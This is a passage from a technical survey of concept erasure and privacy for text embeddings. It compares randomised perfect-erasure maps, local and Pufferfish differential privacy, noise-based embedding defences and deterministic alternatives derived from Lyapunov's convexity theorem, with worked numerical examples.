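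Utility can also be measured in something other than bits. Rassouli and Gündüz number the four vectors 1 to 4 and look for the output that allows the number to be estimated with the smallest average squared error. The corners stay the same, but the best map now uses the pair x₃ and x₄, which the original map never used, and drops the pair x₁ and x₃, because confusing neighbouring numbers produces smaller errors. The average squared error is 0.24, compared with 1.11 without the output. If the aim is to guess the vector correctly as often as possible, the original map is best again, and the guesser succeeds 72 per cent of the time instead of 50.

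Asoodeh and colleagues asked when the amount of information that can survive equals a simpler quantity, the information left in X once the vector's gender odds are known. Rassouli and Gündüz found that the amount that can survive is never less than this quantity and can be more. In the example, each of the four vectors has a different share of women, so knowing the odds identifies the vector and the simpler quantity is zero, yet 0.915 bits can survive. Any difference between these vectors is evidence about gender. The randomised map blends vectors until that evidence cancels, and a function that can only merge vectors has far fewer ways to cancel it.

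The method's weakness is that it needs the exact probability of each value of the property for every vector. The number of corners also grows quickly, and with 10,000 vectors and a two-valued property there are about 50 million pairs to consider. Zamani and Skoglund note that the program becomes hard to solve as the number of values increases, and they favour constructions based on the functional representation lemma because these are simple to compute.

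### Fresh coin flips give the group away

All of these guarantees cover a single release. Calmon and colleagues explicitly assume that the data owner discloses information only once. If the owner makes several releases, each with fresh random numbers, the protection can disappear quickly.

Suppose the coin-flipping map processes the same item five times. An item from group 1 gives the same output each time, since b always becomes z₁ and c always becomes z₂. An item from group 0 gives five independent coin flips, which all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. An attacker can guess group 0 if the outputs differ and group 1 if they agree. The guess is always right for group 1 and right 15 times in 16 for group 0, so the overall accuracy is

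(1 + 15/16) / 2 = 31/32 ≈ 97 per cent

After n releases, the attacker guesses the property correctly with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This is 50 per cent after one release, which is no better than chance, and 75 per cent after two. Five releases reveal 0.83 of the property's one bit.

This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. Each output is independent of the group, but the five outputs together are not, because an attacker can use repeated draws from the same X to estimate its output probabilities. In Rassouli and Gündüz's example, all four vectors have different output probabilities, so enough draws would identify X and reveal everything it contains about gender. A deterministic map avoids this problem because repeating it always gives the same output.

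The remedy is to draw once for each item, store the result and release the same Z every time. Instead of storing the result, a system can compute the draw from a secret key and the item's identifier. The key must stay secret because anyone who knows the coin flips can undo their effect. If an attacker knows that a particular coin would have sent a to z₁, an output of z₂ proves that the item belongs to group 1.

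Each person also needs a separate coin flip, even though many people in group 0 may share the vector a. If the system stores one flip for the vector itself, everyone in group 0 gets the same output, and the map becomes a fixed function that leaks. Storing flips doesn't help when a person submits a slightly edited biography that the system treats as new, or when someone runs a model with a randomised layer many times on the same text. Perfect erasure has no built-in way to limit the damage from these repetitions, whereas differential privacy counts them against a budget.

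## The case for noise with a differential privacy guarantee

Perfect erasure depends on knowing how common each vector is in each group, and its protection can fail when someone releases the same item twice. Local differential privacy assumes nothing about the groups, and its leakage adds up predictably over repeated releases. However, even a single release can leak some information about the property, and the noise blurs the useful information in X as much as it blurs the property.

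A randomised map M satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

At ε = 0, every input has the same output distribution, so Z carries no information about the input. At ε = 1, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely from one input as from another.

"Local" means that each vector gets its noise before anyone else sees it. In the central version, a trusted curator keeps the raw data and adds noise only to the statistics or models it publishes. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe this as a promise that taking part in a study will hardly affect the participant. The study can still find that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer can still charge smokers more, whether or not they took part. The central version is therefore little use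 for erasure, because a probe trained with that guarantee on other people's vectors could still predict gender from a new one.

### Randomised response

The oldest example is a survey technique that Warner proposed in 1965. A respondent asked a sensitive yes-or-no question flips a coin in private. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024, *Differential Privacy*).

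People with the sensitive trait then say "yes" with probability 3/4, and people without it with probability 1/4. Each answer is three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from a single answer whether a person has the trait.

The survey still works, because the noise averages out. If a share π of the population has the trait, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + π/2. When 350 of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate of π is 20 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone answered truthfully. But a representation usually has to be useful for one item at a time, for example to predict one person's profession, so the noise can't be averaged out.

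### Why no fixed function qualifies

A deterministic map f satisfies the definition only if it is constant. The proof takes two lines:

Suppose f(x) ≠ f(x′), and let S contain only f(x). Then the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0, which is false for every finite ε.

Here the need for randomness arises because the definition compares individual inputs, and a fixed function can make two inputs indistinguishable only by giving them the same output. Maps fitted to the group distributions, by contrast, need randomness only when the groups' probabilities fail to match. In the evenly split four-cluster example, keeping the first coordinate erases gender perfectly. Local differential privacy still rules out this map because women at (1, 1) and women at (−1, −1) get different outputs, even though that difference reveals nothing about gender. Comparing only women with men would also rule it out, because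 a fixed function that gives every woman the same output as every man is constant too.

Perfect erasure doesn't imply local differential privacy for randomised maps either. The coin-flipping map for three vectors erases the group, but it never sends b to z₂ and always sends c there, so it isn't locally differentially private for any finite ε.

### What the guarantee means for a property

Suppose women and men are equally common. The probability that a woman's output falls in S is an average of P(M(x) ∈ S) over the women's vectors, and the probability for a man is an average over the men's. No term in one average exceeds e^ε times any term in the other, so the averages obey the same limit. Seeing an output can therefore change the odds that the person is a woman by a factor of at most e^ε. The odds start even, so no probe of any kind can be right more often than

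e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

If two groups are equally common, an attacker can guess a person's group with at most 52.5 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.1, 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 99.995 per cent at ε = 10. At ε = 1, the leakage is at most 0.16 bits. If 80 per cent of people are men, an attacker's confidence that a particular person is a man can rise to at most 92 per cent at ε = 1. These limits require no estimate of the groups' distributions, and they also cover anything someone later computes from Z.

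The same limits apply to every other property. At ε = 1, if half the people were nurses, no classifier could identify them with more than 73 per cent accuracy. If the twenty-eight occupations in the biographies were equally common, no classifier could name the right one more than 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent by guessing. Local differential privacy cannot treat gender and profession differently, whereas a map fitted to the groups can hide gender completely and still keep most of what distinguishes one nurse from another.

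### How much noise it takes

The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise n to each number in a vector, with a density proportional to exp(−|n|/b). The scale b has to match the data:

b = Δ / ε

The L1 distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, and the sensitivity Δ is the largest possible such distance. Moving the input by a distance d changes the density at any output by a factor of at most e^(d/b). Since d never exceeds Δ, the factor never exceeds e^ε.

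Raw representations have no greatest distance, so one has to clip them first. Take a vector of 768 numbers, the size that the standard version of BERT produces, and shrink it where necessary until the absolute values add up to at most 1. Two such vectors can be a distance of 2 apart, so ε = 10 requires b = 0.2. The noise in each coordinate has variance 2b² = 0.08, and the whole noise vector has a typical length of

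√(768 × 0.08) ≈ 7.8

The clipped vector has a length of at most 1. If all its entries have the same magnitude, its length is 0.036, and the noise is more than 200 times as long.

Even with this much noise, the formal guarantee only limits an attacker's accuracy to 99.995 per cent, because it has to cover the worst pair of inputs. Two vectors could put all their weight on the same coordinate with opposite signs. The noise hardly protects such extreme vectors, and an attacker who knew that the input was one of the two would identify it 99.7 per cent of the time. For two more ordinary vectors, which spread their weight evenly with random signs, the same attacker would be right only about 55 per cent of the time, because the noise destroys almost all the information in them.

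The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise instead. The ratio between two shifted normal densities grows without limit in the tails, so this mechanism needs a looser definition with a small allowance δ:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

For ε below 1, a sufficient standard deviation is

σ = Δ₂ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ₂ is the greatest ordinary, straight-line distance between two inputs. For vectors of length at most 1, with ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 10.8 and the noise vector is about 300 long. Laplace noise for the same vectors would be about 2,400 long, because their L1 distance can reach 55. Normal noise is therefore usually the better choice in high dimensions, but 300 times the length of the signal is still ruinous.

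### Noise blurs a difference without removing it

Huang and colleagues' example of two bell curves showed that added noise never brings the best probe all the way down to guessing. Suppose X is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its average is 0 among women and 1 among men. The best probe guesses "man" above 0.5 and is right 69 per cent of the time. Adding normal noise with standard deviation 3 raises the overall standard deviation to √10, or 3.16, and lowers the best probe's accuracy to

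Φ(0.5 / 3.16) ≈ 56 per cent

Added noise can't equalise any other pair of different distributions either, since blurring with normal or Laplace noise is a reversible operation.

By this point Z retains less than 0.1 bits of information about X. A fixed function that outputs the distance between X and 0.5 preserves far more and still erases gender perfectly, as dropping the sign did in the earlier example.

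Weak traces also add up across coordinates. If 100 independent coordinates each differ between the groups in this way, and each receives noise with standard deviation 3, a probe that pools them identifies the group correctly 94 per cent of the time. Hiding a property that many coordinates carry weakly therefore takes much more noise per coordinate than hiding it in a single one.

### Releasing more than once

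When the same item goes through several differentially private maps with independent random draws, the values of ε add. The probability of a series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the limits on the probability ratios multiply, and e^ε₁ times e^ε₂ is e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This composition property lets a data owner set a total budget and stop when the releases have used it up.

Five releases at ε = 1 have a total ε of 5, which raises the limit on a probe's accuracy from 73 to 99.3 per cent. In some cases the probe's accuracy stays well below this limit. For example, if the map is a randomised response that reports gender truthfully 73 per cent of the time, a majority vote over five answers is right 88 per cent of the time. The coin-flipping map has no finite ε, so this kind of limit doesn't apply to its repeated releases.

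Repeating a fixed function is safe, but combining its releases can reveal private information. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a company that reports an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person and then reports an average of $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns $630,000. They argue that a perfectly accurate, deterministic method can't protect privacy when releases are combined, so randomness is essential. This argument is convincing for a database that must answer many questions, but less convincing for a representation that its owner edits once and publishes in one form.

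### Protecting only a named secret

Pufferfish privacy keeps the ratio e^ε but applies it to groups. The data owner lists the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, along with the distributions that the data might follow. With gender as the secret, the requirement is

P(M(X) ∈ S | woman) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X) ∈ S | man)

and the same with women and men exchanged, for every listed distribution. If the list contains only the true distribution, ε = 0 is exactly perfect erasure. If every pair of inputs counts as a pair of secrets and the list contains all distributions, Pufferfish becomes local differential privacy.

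*Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) illustrates how its requirement differs from differential privacy with a company that wants to publish average salaries in four departments without revealing whether more than two people in a department got a raise. More than two did in human resources and IT, but not in public relations or research. An approach based on differential privacy would make each department in the first pair indistinguishable from each in the second, which takes four comparisons. Pufferfish privacy only requires the first pair as a whole to be indistinguishable from the second, which leaves room for more accurate figures.

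Pufferfish can require much less noise than local differential privacy. In the example of two bell curves, X can take any value, so local differential privacy without clipping would require unlimited noise. The Wasserstein mechanism, a general method for Pufferfish, instead sets the noise by the greatest distance that any probability has to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Here that distance is 1, because shifting the women's curve by 1 produces the men's, so Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough. However, using the mechanism requires knowing the distributions, and the distance takes a lot of computation when there are many secrets.

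Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, use the framework to protect facts about a whole dataset, such as the proportion of women among an insurer's customers, or about the population it came from. That is a different aim from hiding one person's gender, but one of their mechanisms carries over. It assumes that the released quantity is normally distributed for each value of the secret, with the same variance v, and it adds normal noise with variance

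σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · (Δ/ε)² − v

where Δ is now the difference between the averages. The data's own variation does part of the hiding, so the mechanism subtracts it. In the two-curve example, with ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.00001, the added noise has a standard deviation of 5.3. If the averages were less than 0.19 apart, the formula would give a negative number, and the mechanism would release X unchanged.

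However, Pufferfish guarantees do not automatically compose over repeated runs. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs a mechanism that leaks nothing about the protected property in one run but can reveal it fully after a second. For gender, the mechanism releases a pair of vectors, a woman's on the left and a man's on the right. One is the real input and the other is drawn at random from the opposite group. The pair has the same distribution whether the real person is a woman or a man, so the erasure is perfect. If no vector occurs in both groups, the pair also keeps the maximum H(X|A) bits of information about the input, because anyone who knows the gender knows which vector is real. But in a second run the real vector stays the same while the other usually changes, which reveals the person's gender.

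Bai and colleagues show that adding more secrets or more distributions to the list doesn't reliably prevent such failures. They also prove that extra inequalities would. With finitely many possible inputs, Pufferfish mechanisms must satisfy these inequalities if their values of ε are to add when the mechanisms are combined, and the inequalities still hold after later processing of the output only if they have the form used in differential privacy. For gender, each woman's vector needs a counterpart among the men's that produces every output with at least e^(−ε) times the probability that her vector does, and each man's vector needs such a counterpart among the women's.

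This is less demanding than comparing every pair of inputs. The fixed function that keeps the first coordinate of the evenly split clusters passes with ε = 0, because each woman shares her output with some of the men. The coin-flipping map fails for every ε, because the vector a can produce both outputs while b and c can each produce only one. In practice, Bai and colleagues recommend starting from a differentially private mechanism and adjusting ε for how strongly the secret influences the rest of the data.

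### Combining noise with an adversary

CAPE (Context-Aware Private Embeddings), from 2021, was an early attempt to provide both general protection and protection of a named property. *You Are What You Write* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2022), by CAPE's developers, describes the method and compares it with others. CAPE rescales the numbers in a language model's representation to lie between 0 and 1, adds Laplace noise, and trains the layers that follow with a reversed gradient from an adversary. The adversary tries to predict the writer's gender, age group or country from a product review, while the main task is to predict the review's star rating.

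Plant and colleagues found that differential privacy alone could seriously harm the main task, and they preferred the hybrid for its better balance. Across the methods and languages they tested, the attackers' relative success fell by up to 40 per cent. However, the simulated attackers learned alongside the rest of the network, and Elazar and Goldberg had already shown experimentally that this can make removal look more complete than it is.

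The formal guarantee was also much weaker than its stated ε of 0.1. The developers took the sensitivity to be 1 because each rescaled number can change by at most 1. But all 768 numbers in the vector can change by 1 at once, so the vector's sensitivity is 768 and the guarantee for the whole vector is ε = 76.8.

### Noise aimed at a concept

A more recent method keeps the guarantee general but changes the shape of the noise. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, want to stop attackers from reconstructing sensitive words from a text embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text. Their method, SPARSE, adds more noise to the coordinates that carry a chosen concept and less to the others. It works in four steps:

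1. The user lists the words to protect, such as names or diseases.
2. The method collects sentences that contain those words and makes a copy of each sentence without them.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the two versions apart from their embeddings, along with a mask that gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps most weights near 0, so the mask selects the few coordinates that the classifier needs.
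4. It adds noise whose spread in each coordinate is proportional to the square root of the weight. Surfaces of equal probability are then ellipsoids, where ordinary noise would have spheres.

The guarantee is a relaxed one called metric local differential privacy, in which the permitted ratio grows with the distance between the inputs:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

Similar texts must have similar output distributions, but very different texts may be easy to tell apart. The guarantee therefore no longer sets a single limit on how well a probe can predict a property. With ε = 10, the probabilities of the same output from two embeddings at a distance of 1 can differ by a factor of up to about 22,000.

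SPARSE also measures d in units that depend on the mask. Tsai and colleagues prove that its guarantee matches that of spherical noise up to constant factors, but the constants can be large. SPARSE raises a coordinate's weight from zero to one millionth, which magnifies distances along that coordinate by a factor of 1,000. In practice, the guarantee covers only the coordinates that the mask selects, and the noise will not hide traces of the concept that the mask misses.

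The table shows results on STS12, a benchmark for judging how similar two sentences are. Leakage is the percentage of sensitive words that an attack called Vec2Text recovers. The task score is out of 100.

| ε | Leakage, spherical noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Task score, spherical noise | Task score, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
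| 40 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| No noise | 60.1 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 74.3 |

SPARSE is better on both measures at every noise level, but the amount of noise matters far more than its shape. The paper's text describes spherical noise at ε = 10 as reducing leakage by 22 per cent, but it reduces leakage to 22 per cent, so the real gap between the methods is three points. A version that uses knowledge of the attacker's model to choose the coordinates does better still, with a leakage of 12.0 and a task score of 67.5 at ε = 10, so finding the right coordinates is evidently part of the difficulty.

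The gain was larger on clinical notes. Without noise, the attack recovered the patient's sex 88 per cent of the time. At ε = 10, that fell to 43 per cent with spherical noise and 28 per cent with SPARSE. Guessing would be right about half the time if the sexes were equally common, so the attack must often have failed to reconstruct the word. A probe trained to predict sex might do much better, so these figures don't show that sex is hidden.

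The choice of attack affected the other results too. On clean STS12 embeddings, Vec2Text recovered more sensitive words than a simple three-layer network that predicts which words are present. But with SPARSE at ε = 10, the network recovered 29.6 per cent and Vec2Text 19.3 per cent.

### Noise fitted to a task

Another approach starts from the information that has to survive. In *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, El Zein and Henderson (2026) train a noise layer to keep what a particular task needs and blur everything else. BERT produces a separate vector for every word or word fragment, so noise that is adequate for one vector may be too weak for the whole set. Their method, NVDP, addresses this problem.

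For each of BERT's vectors, the layer computes an average, a variance and a weight. It then draws a new vector from the normal distribution with that average and variance, and also draws the final weights at random. The owner shares only these random draws. Training minimises the task error plus two penalties, one for vectors that carry too much information and one for weights that carry too much. The penalty on weights can remove a vector altogether. El Zein and Henderson also cut the usual shortcut connection around the layer, because it would let the original vectors bypass the noise.

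NVDP's accuracy was close to that of BERT models without privacy noise. It scored 83.0 per cent at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, compared with 82.4 for a regularised BERT, and 91.7 per cent at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.9 for plain BERT.

El Zein and Henderson measure privacy with the Rényi divergence, which compares the output distributions of two texts. A parameter called the order determines how much the rare, most revealing outputs count. At the highest order, only the largest ratio between an output's two probabilities counts, as in differential privacy. At order 1, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler average. They use order 1.1, close to the average, and report the largest divergence over all pairs of texts in the test set. This was 0.34 for NVDP and 2.98 for noise of a fixed size on the paraphrase task, and 0.19 and 2.30 on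 the film reviews.

These divergences can't be on the usual scale. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most D between two texts limits anyone's accuracy in telling their outputs apart to

1/2 + 1/2 · √(D/2)

For D = 0.19 this limit is 65 per cent, and it applies to any two equally large groups of texts. Positive and negative reviews are two such groups, and the classifier separates them with 91.7 per cent accuracy using only the noisy outputs. Some pair of reviews must therefore have a divergence of at least 1.39. The figure for fixed noise is also too low for the accuracy reported with it, so the published values may be averages over coordinates or words. In that case the ranking of the methods could still be right, but the absolute values would be weak evidence of how well any text is hidden.

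Even correct values would describe only the texts in the test set, since the method has no proven limit for other inputs. El Zein and Henderson also convert their results into a guarantee that compares each text with a typical one. For the film reviews, ε is about 11, which allows probability ratios in the tens of thousands. NVDP also doesn't target any particular property, so if gender helps with the task, training favors keeping it.

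### What an attacker can recover from noisy embeddings

Much of the noise used in practice is far weaker than any of these guarantees require. People often add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate, which gives a noise vector about 0.28 long for an embedding of 768 numbers. This noise hardly affects later tasks, and it greatly weakens standard attacks that reconstruct text.

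Wang, Cui and colleagues showed in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (August 2026) that this protection depends on the attacker ignoring the noise. Their attack estimates and removes the noise before reconstructing the text, without seeing the clean embeddings of the texts it targets. It recovered most of the words in short passages. On a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match, the reconstructions scored 0.77, compared with 0.87 from clean embeddings. Doubling the noise lowered the score only to 0.72. A second embedding model was harder to attack, but the reconstructions still scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 without noise.

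This result is unsurprising given how much noise the Gaussian mechanism requires. For vectors of length 1, a guarantee with ε = 0.9 needs a standard deviation of about 10.8, roughly a thousand times the usual 0.01. At 0.01, anyone deciding which of two candidate texts produced a noisy embedding will almost always be right, even if the texts' original embeddings are only 0.1 apart. The noise is too small to make one text's embedding look like another's, which is also why search still works.

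## Whether randomness is strictly necessary

In every example so far where perfect erasure needed random numbers, the data had only a few possible vectors, each shared by many people. In the three-vector example, everyone in group 0 has the vector a, so a fixed function can't give half of them one output and half the other. Suppose instead that group 0's vectors are spread evenly along a short segment centred on a. A fixed function can then send the left half of the segment to z₁ and the right half to z₂, and treat b and c as before. Each group receives each output half the time. A person's exact position on the segment, which may mean nothing in itself, replaces the random number.

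### The theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, proved that this trick always works when the groups' distributions are atomless, meaning that no single vector has positive probability. They wanted to know whether a statistician who must choose among finitely many actions ever gains by choosing at random. For erasure, the theorem covers finitely many groups, each with an atomless distribution, and a randomised map with finitely many outputs. Let ηⱼ(x) be the probability that the map gives output j to the vector x. Then there is a fixed function f with

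P(f(X) = j | group i) = E[ηⱼ(X) | group i]

for every output j and every group i. If the randomised map hides the group perfectly, so does f.

The proof rests on a theorem that Lyapunov published in 1940. Take any set of vectors and write down the share of each group that falls in it. With two groups, every set gives a point in a square. Lyapunov proved that for atomless distributions these points form a convex set, so if two points belong to it, the whole line between them does too. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

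1. The empty set gives the point (0, 0), and the set of all vectors gives (1, 1). The point (c, c) lies between them, so some set contains exactly the share c of both groups.
2. The same argument works inside any region. One can therefore cut a region into pieces of any chosen proportions, with the same proportions in every group.
3. Suppose the randomised map uses only finitely many different lists of output probabilities. Each list applies in one region. Cutting that region in the listed proportions, and giving each piece its own output, produces f.
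4. Any other randomised map has the same output probabilities in every group as some map with finitely many lists. This is because the attainable probabilities form a closed convex body whose corners all come from fixed functions, and every point of the body is a weighted average of finitely many corners.

Normal distributions illustrate the first step. Let X have standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 among women and mean 1 among men. Multiply X by 10 and round down. The result is even for exactly half of the women and half of the men, because reflecting either curve about its mean swaps the even and odd values. If the men's mean were any other number, the share of men with an even result would still differ from one half by less than 10⁻²⁰⁰. Fine detail of this kind acts almost like a fair coin flip for any smooth distribution that is wide compared with the detail.

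The fixed function f has higher utility, measured in bits, than a map whose output depends on random numbers. Utility is H(Z) − H(Z|X). Both maps have the same H(Z), but H(Z|X) is zero for a function. The extra information isn't useful, though. For example, a map that ignores X and flips a coin keeps no information about X. The even-or-odd test that replaces it keeps one bit, but that bit only describes a decimal digit.

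The theorem also shows that f can preserve accuracy on a task. Treating each combination of gender and profession as a separate group produces 56 groups for the biographies. The function f then gives each group the same output probabilities as the randomised map, so a profession classifier that uses Z performs exactly as well with either one.

The number of outputs matters. According to *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets* (Dai and Feinberg, 2010), Edwards extended the theorem to countably many outputs. *Purification of measure-valued maps* (Loeb and Sun, 2006) gives a counterexample showing that it can fail with a continuum of outputs. To see the difficulty, suppose x lies between 0 and 1, with density 1 in one group and 2x in the other, and a random map outputs x or −x with equal probability. The ratio of the densities is different at every x, so a function that matches the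 map's outputs in both groups must also send each x to either x or −x. It can pick only one sign for each x, so it can't produce both with equal density.

Hiding the group avoids this problem because every group then needs the same output distribution. One can halve the space repeatedly, splitting every group equally each time, and treat the sequence of halves containing a point as the binary digits of a number. That number is uniform between 0 and 1 in every group, and a further function can turn it into any other distribution. With a continuum of outputs, a fixed function may not exactly match everything else the randomised map preserved. Even then, Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved that a fixed function can match any finite list of average losses, as described in *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges* (2011).

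### Folding a single coordinate

For the two normal groups, with averages of 0 and 1, a simple fixed function is enough. It is the distance from 0.5, which came up earlier as an alternative to added noise:

Z = |X − 0.5|

Reflection about 0.5 turns the women's curve into the men's. A woman is therefore as likely to be at 0.5 + t as a man is to be at 0.5 − t, and the other way round. Adding the two sides together gives Z the same density in both groups:

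φ(t + 0.5) + φ(t − 0.5)

where φ is the standard normal density. Gender is gone completely. If the groups are equally large, the fold loses exactly one bit about X, namely which side of 0.5 it was on.

Linear erasure has no comparable option. Only multiplying this coordinate by zero makes the averages equal, so LEACE returns the same number for everyone.

Rassouli and Gündüz give another example, in which X is uniform between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0 and 2 in the other. The fractional part of X, which is what remains after subtracting the whole number, is uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups. Dividing that interval into M equal pieces and releasing only which piece contains the fractional part keeps log₂ M bits of information about X, and M can be arbitrarily large. They take this as a sign that mutual information is a counterintuitive measure for continuous data.

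They also proved that, if the groups are equally common, no map that hides the group can stay closer to X on average than the fractional part plus 0.25, even with random numbers. That output has an average squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.27 for a constant.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a more general result of this kind. They study predictions of a quantity such as salary, and look for the prediction with the smallest squared error among those that are independent of a two-valued group label. If the prediction may use the label, the answer is simple. One finds a person's rank within their own group, then averages the predictions that hold that rank in each group, weighted by group size. A woman at the 80th percentile of the women's predictions receives the average of the women's and men's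 80th percentiles. This needs no random numbers as long as no two people tie, which is what the atomless condition ensures. (The earlier construction on the unit interval drew a random point from each vector's segment. Without atoms the segments shrink to points, so there is nothing left to draw.)

Divol and Gaucher prove that, under a slightly stronger condition than the absence of atoms, the best prediction without the label is still a fixed function and is unique. It depends on two numbers, the best unconstrained prediction and how much more common the person's vector is in one group than in the other, but it has no explicit formula.

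They also found that if every vector could belong to either group, and the unconstrained prediction isn't already independent of the group, then no function of X alone can both produce predictions that are independent of the group and keep everyone within a group in their original order. The fold, for example, gives 0.3 to a woman at 0.2 and 0.1 to a woman at 0.6, which reverses their order.

### Atoms in real data

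An obvious objection to the theorem is that real data always have atoms. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, point out that a computer stores a vector as floating-point numbers, so the vector has only finitely many possible values. Texts are also discrete, so a deterministic network can produce only a discrete set of vectors from them. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* justifies its assumption of finitely many vectors on the grounds that English has finitely many words.

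With atoms, exact erasure at the highest utility requires randomness unless the groups' probabilities happen to match. How much a fixed function must leak depends on the size of the atoms. Elton and Hill (1987), in *A generalization of Lyapounov's convexity theorem to measures with atoms*, proved that if no atom has a probability above α, the points in Lyapunov's theorem come within αk/2 of filling a convex set, where k is the number of groups.

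Suppose no vector makes up more than 1 in 100,000 of either of two groups. Then for any randomised map with two outputs, some fixed function matches the map's output shares in each group to within 1 in 100,000. If the randomised map hides gender perfectly and the groups are equally large, a probe of the fixed function's output beats chance by at most one correct guess in 100,000.

Rounding creates atoms far smaller than that. Near 1, ordinary 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, so no single value of a standard normal variable stored in this format has a probability above about 3 in 100 million. Large atoms come from repetition in the data. A word always has the same entry in a table of word vectors, so a common word such as "nurse" can be a large atom if words are weighted by how often people use them. In the three-vector example, α is 1 and Elton and Hill's bound gives no information.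 The reply is therefore correct for coarse data, but for vectors of long and varied texts, the leak it describes is too small to measure.

### Finding a usable function

The theorem proves that a fixed function exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute it. The suitable set that Lyapunov's theorem guarantees may be scattered through the space in countless tiny pieces. Randomised maps for finite data can be constructed explicitly, so this objection applies mainly to the fixed functions that replace them.

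Cotter and colleagues studied how to approximate a classifier that answers "yes" with probability f(x) by one that always gives the same answer to the same input. Their method uses a hash function to turn x into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but depends only on x. The new classifier answers "yes" if f(x) is at least roughly that number. They proved that it comes close to the original on overall performance measures, such as the rate of "yes" answers in a group, when no single input makes up a large share of the data. Conversely, if one input x makes up a share q of the data, any classifier that always gives x the same answer must differ from the original on some performance measure by at least q times the smaller of f(x) and 1 − f(x).

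The usual alternative to hashing is to answer "yes" whenever f(x) exceeds one half. In experiments, hashing came closer than this method to the original classifier's main performance score on the test data for five of six datasets. On data about law students, the usual method changed the score by 0.099 and hashing changed it by 0.001.

The same method can replace the coin in an erasure map. Suppose the map should give everyone one of two outputs with equal probability, and there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men with distinct vectors. Hashing splits each group slightly unevenly, so someone who knows the function can guess gender from the output with about 50.9 per cent accuracy on average. With 100,000 of each, the figure is about 50.1 per cent. But like any other fixed function, hashing fails if many people share one vector.

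Hashed maps can also change abruptly between similar inputs. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing can be almost as unfair to similar inputs as possible. On the datasets they construct, the original classifier treats all inputs nearly alike, but the hashed version gives any two of them different answers about half the time. A randomised map also sends similar inputs to different outputs, but its probabilities can change smoothly from one input to the next. A hashed map lacks this smoothness, so running the model at lower numerical precision could change a large share of the outputs.

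Irregularity also weakens the protection that fixed functions give against repeated releases. Cotter and colleagues describe a spammer who gets past a hashed filter by sending many copies of a message that differ only in their spaces. Slightly edited biographies would defeat a hashed erasure map in the same way, and they also defeat stored coin flips.

Wu and colleagues consider a smoother alternative, in which a single random threshold applies to everyone. This fully preserves the similar treatment of similar inputs, but it doesn't suit erasure because everyone in a cluster has the same f(x) and therefore gets the same output, so the randomness no longer splits the cluster. Their compromise uses a hash that usually gives nearby inputs the same value. For erasure, the regions that share a hash value would have to be wide enough that small edits usually don't change the value, but narrow enough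 to divide each cluster many times.

### How exactly the distributions must be known

The fold hides gender only because 0.5 is exactly halfway between the two averages. Suppose the men's average is 1.1 instead. The distance from 0.5, Z, then tends to be a little greater for men, and the best probe predicts "man" whenever Z is above about 1.05. It is right for 37.4 per cent of the men and 65.0 per cent of the women, or 51.2 per cent overall if the groups are equally large. The leakage is about 0.0007 bits.

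An error of 0.1 is typical for an average estimated from 100 people. In one coordinate it does little harm compared with leaving X unedited, which would let a probe identify gender 71 per cent of the time. But a probe that combined 100 independent coordinates with errors of this size would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Moving each fold to the true midpoint would remove the leak. If the groups also differed in spread, no single fold would work, and a function that removed gender exactly would have to be more complicated.

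Fitted randomised maps such as PEF have the same weakness. Replacing the random coin flip with a variable's last digits makes it only slightly worse, because the last digits of a smoothly distributed variable are nearly uniform, whatever the exact shape of the distribution.

### When no map of X alone can work

So far the property has had finitely many values. When A and X are instead jointly normal with a nonzero correlation ρ, random numbers don't help either.

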